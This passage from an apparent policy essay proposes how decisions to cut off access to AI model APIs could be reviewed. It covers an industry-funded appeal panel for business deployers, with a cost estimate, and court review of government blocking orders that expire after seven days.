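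Legislators could extend the platform rules to model APIs with few new provisions. They would need a stronger emergency exception, because a criminal with a capable model can usually do more damage in 30 days than a marketplace seller with a bad listing.

### An outside reviewer

It seems unsafe to let either model companies or governments be the only judge of their own decisions to cut off access. Model companies can see the traffic and act within minutes, so it makes sense for them to act first, but someone else should be able to reverse the decision. When a deployer is cut off, that could be a small panel that the industry pays for but doesn't appoint. The panel would have two weeks to decide and could see the model company's evidence in confidence.

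Such a panel couldn't hear every appeal. Anthropic alone received about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026, many of them presumably from individuals. Business deployers are a much smaller group. Suppose a model company has 50,000 of them, 1% lose access each year, and half of those appeal. At two working days per case, the 250 appeals would need two or three full-time reviewers. If three reviewers cost $200,000 a year each, splitting the cost among all deployers would add $12 a year to each one's bill.

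Courts need to review government orders to cut off access, because an industry-funded panel would have little authority over the Commerce Department. A law could let officials block a model or a deployer immediately, but the order would expire after seven days unless a judge extended it. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Under that rule, the government would have had to show a judge its case against Fable by June 19, four days before Legion sued. Deployers like Legion should also have a right to be heard, since the model company may prefer to settle quietly with a government that can also block its next model.
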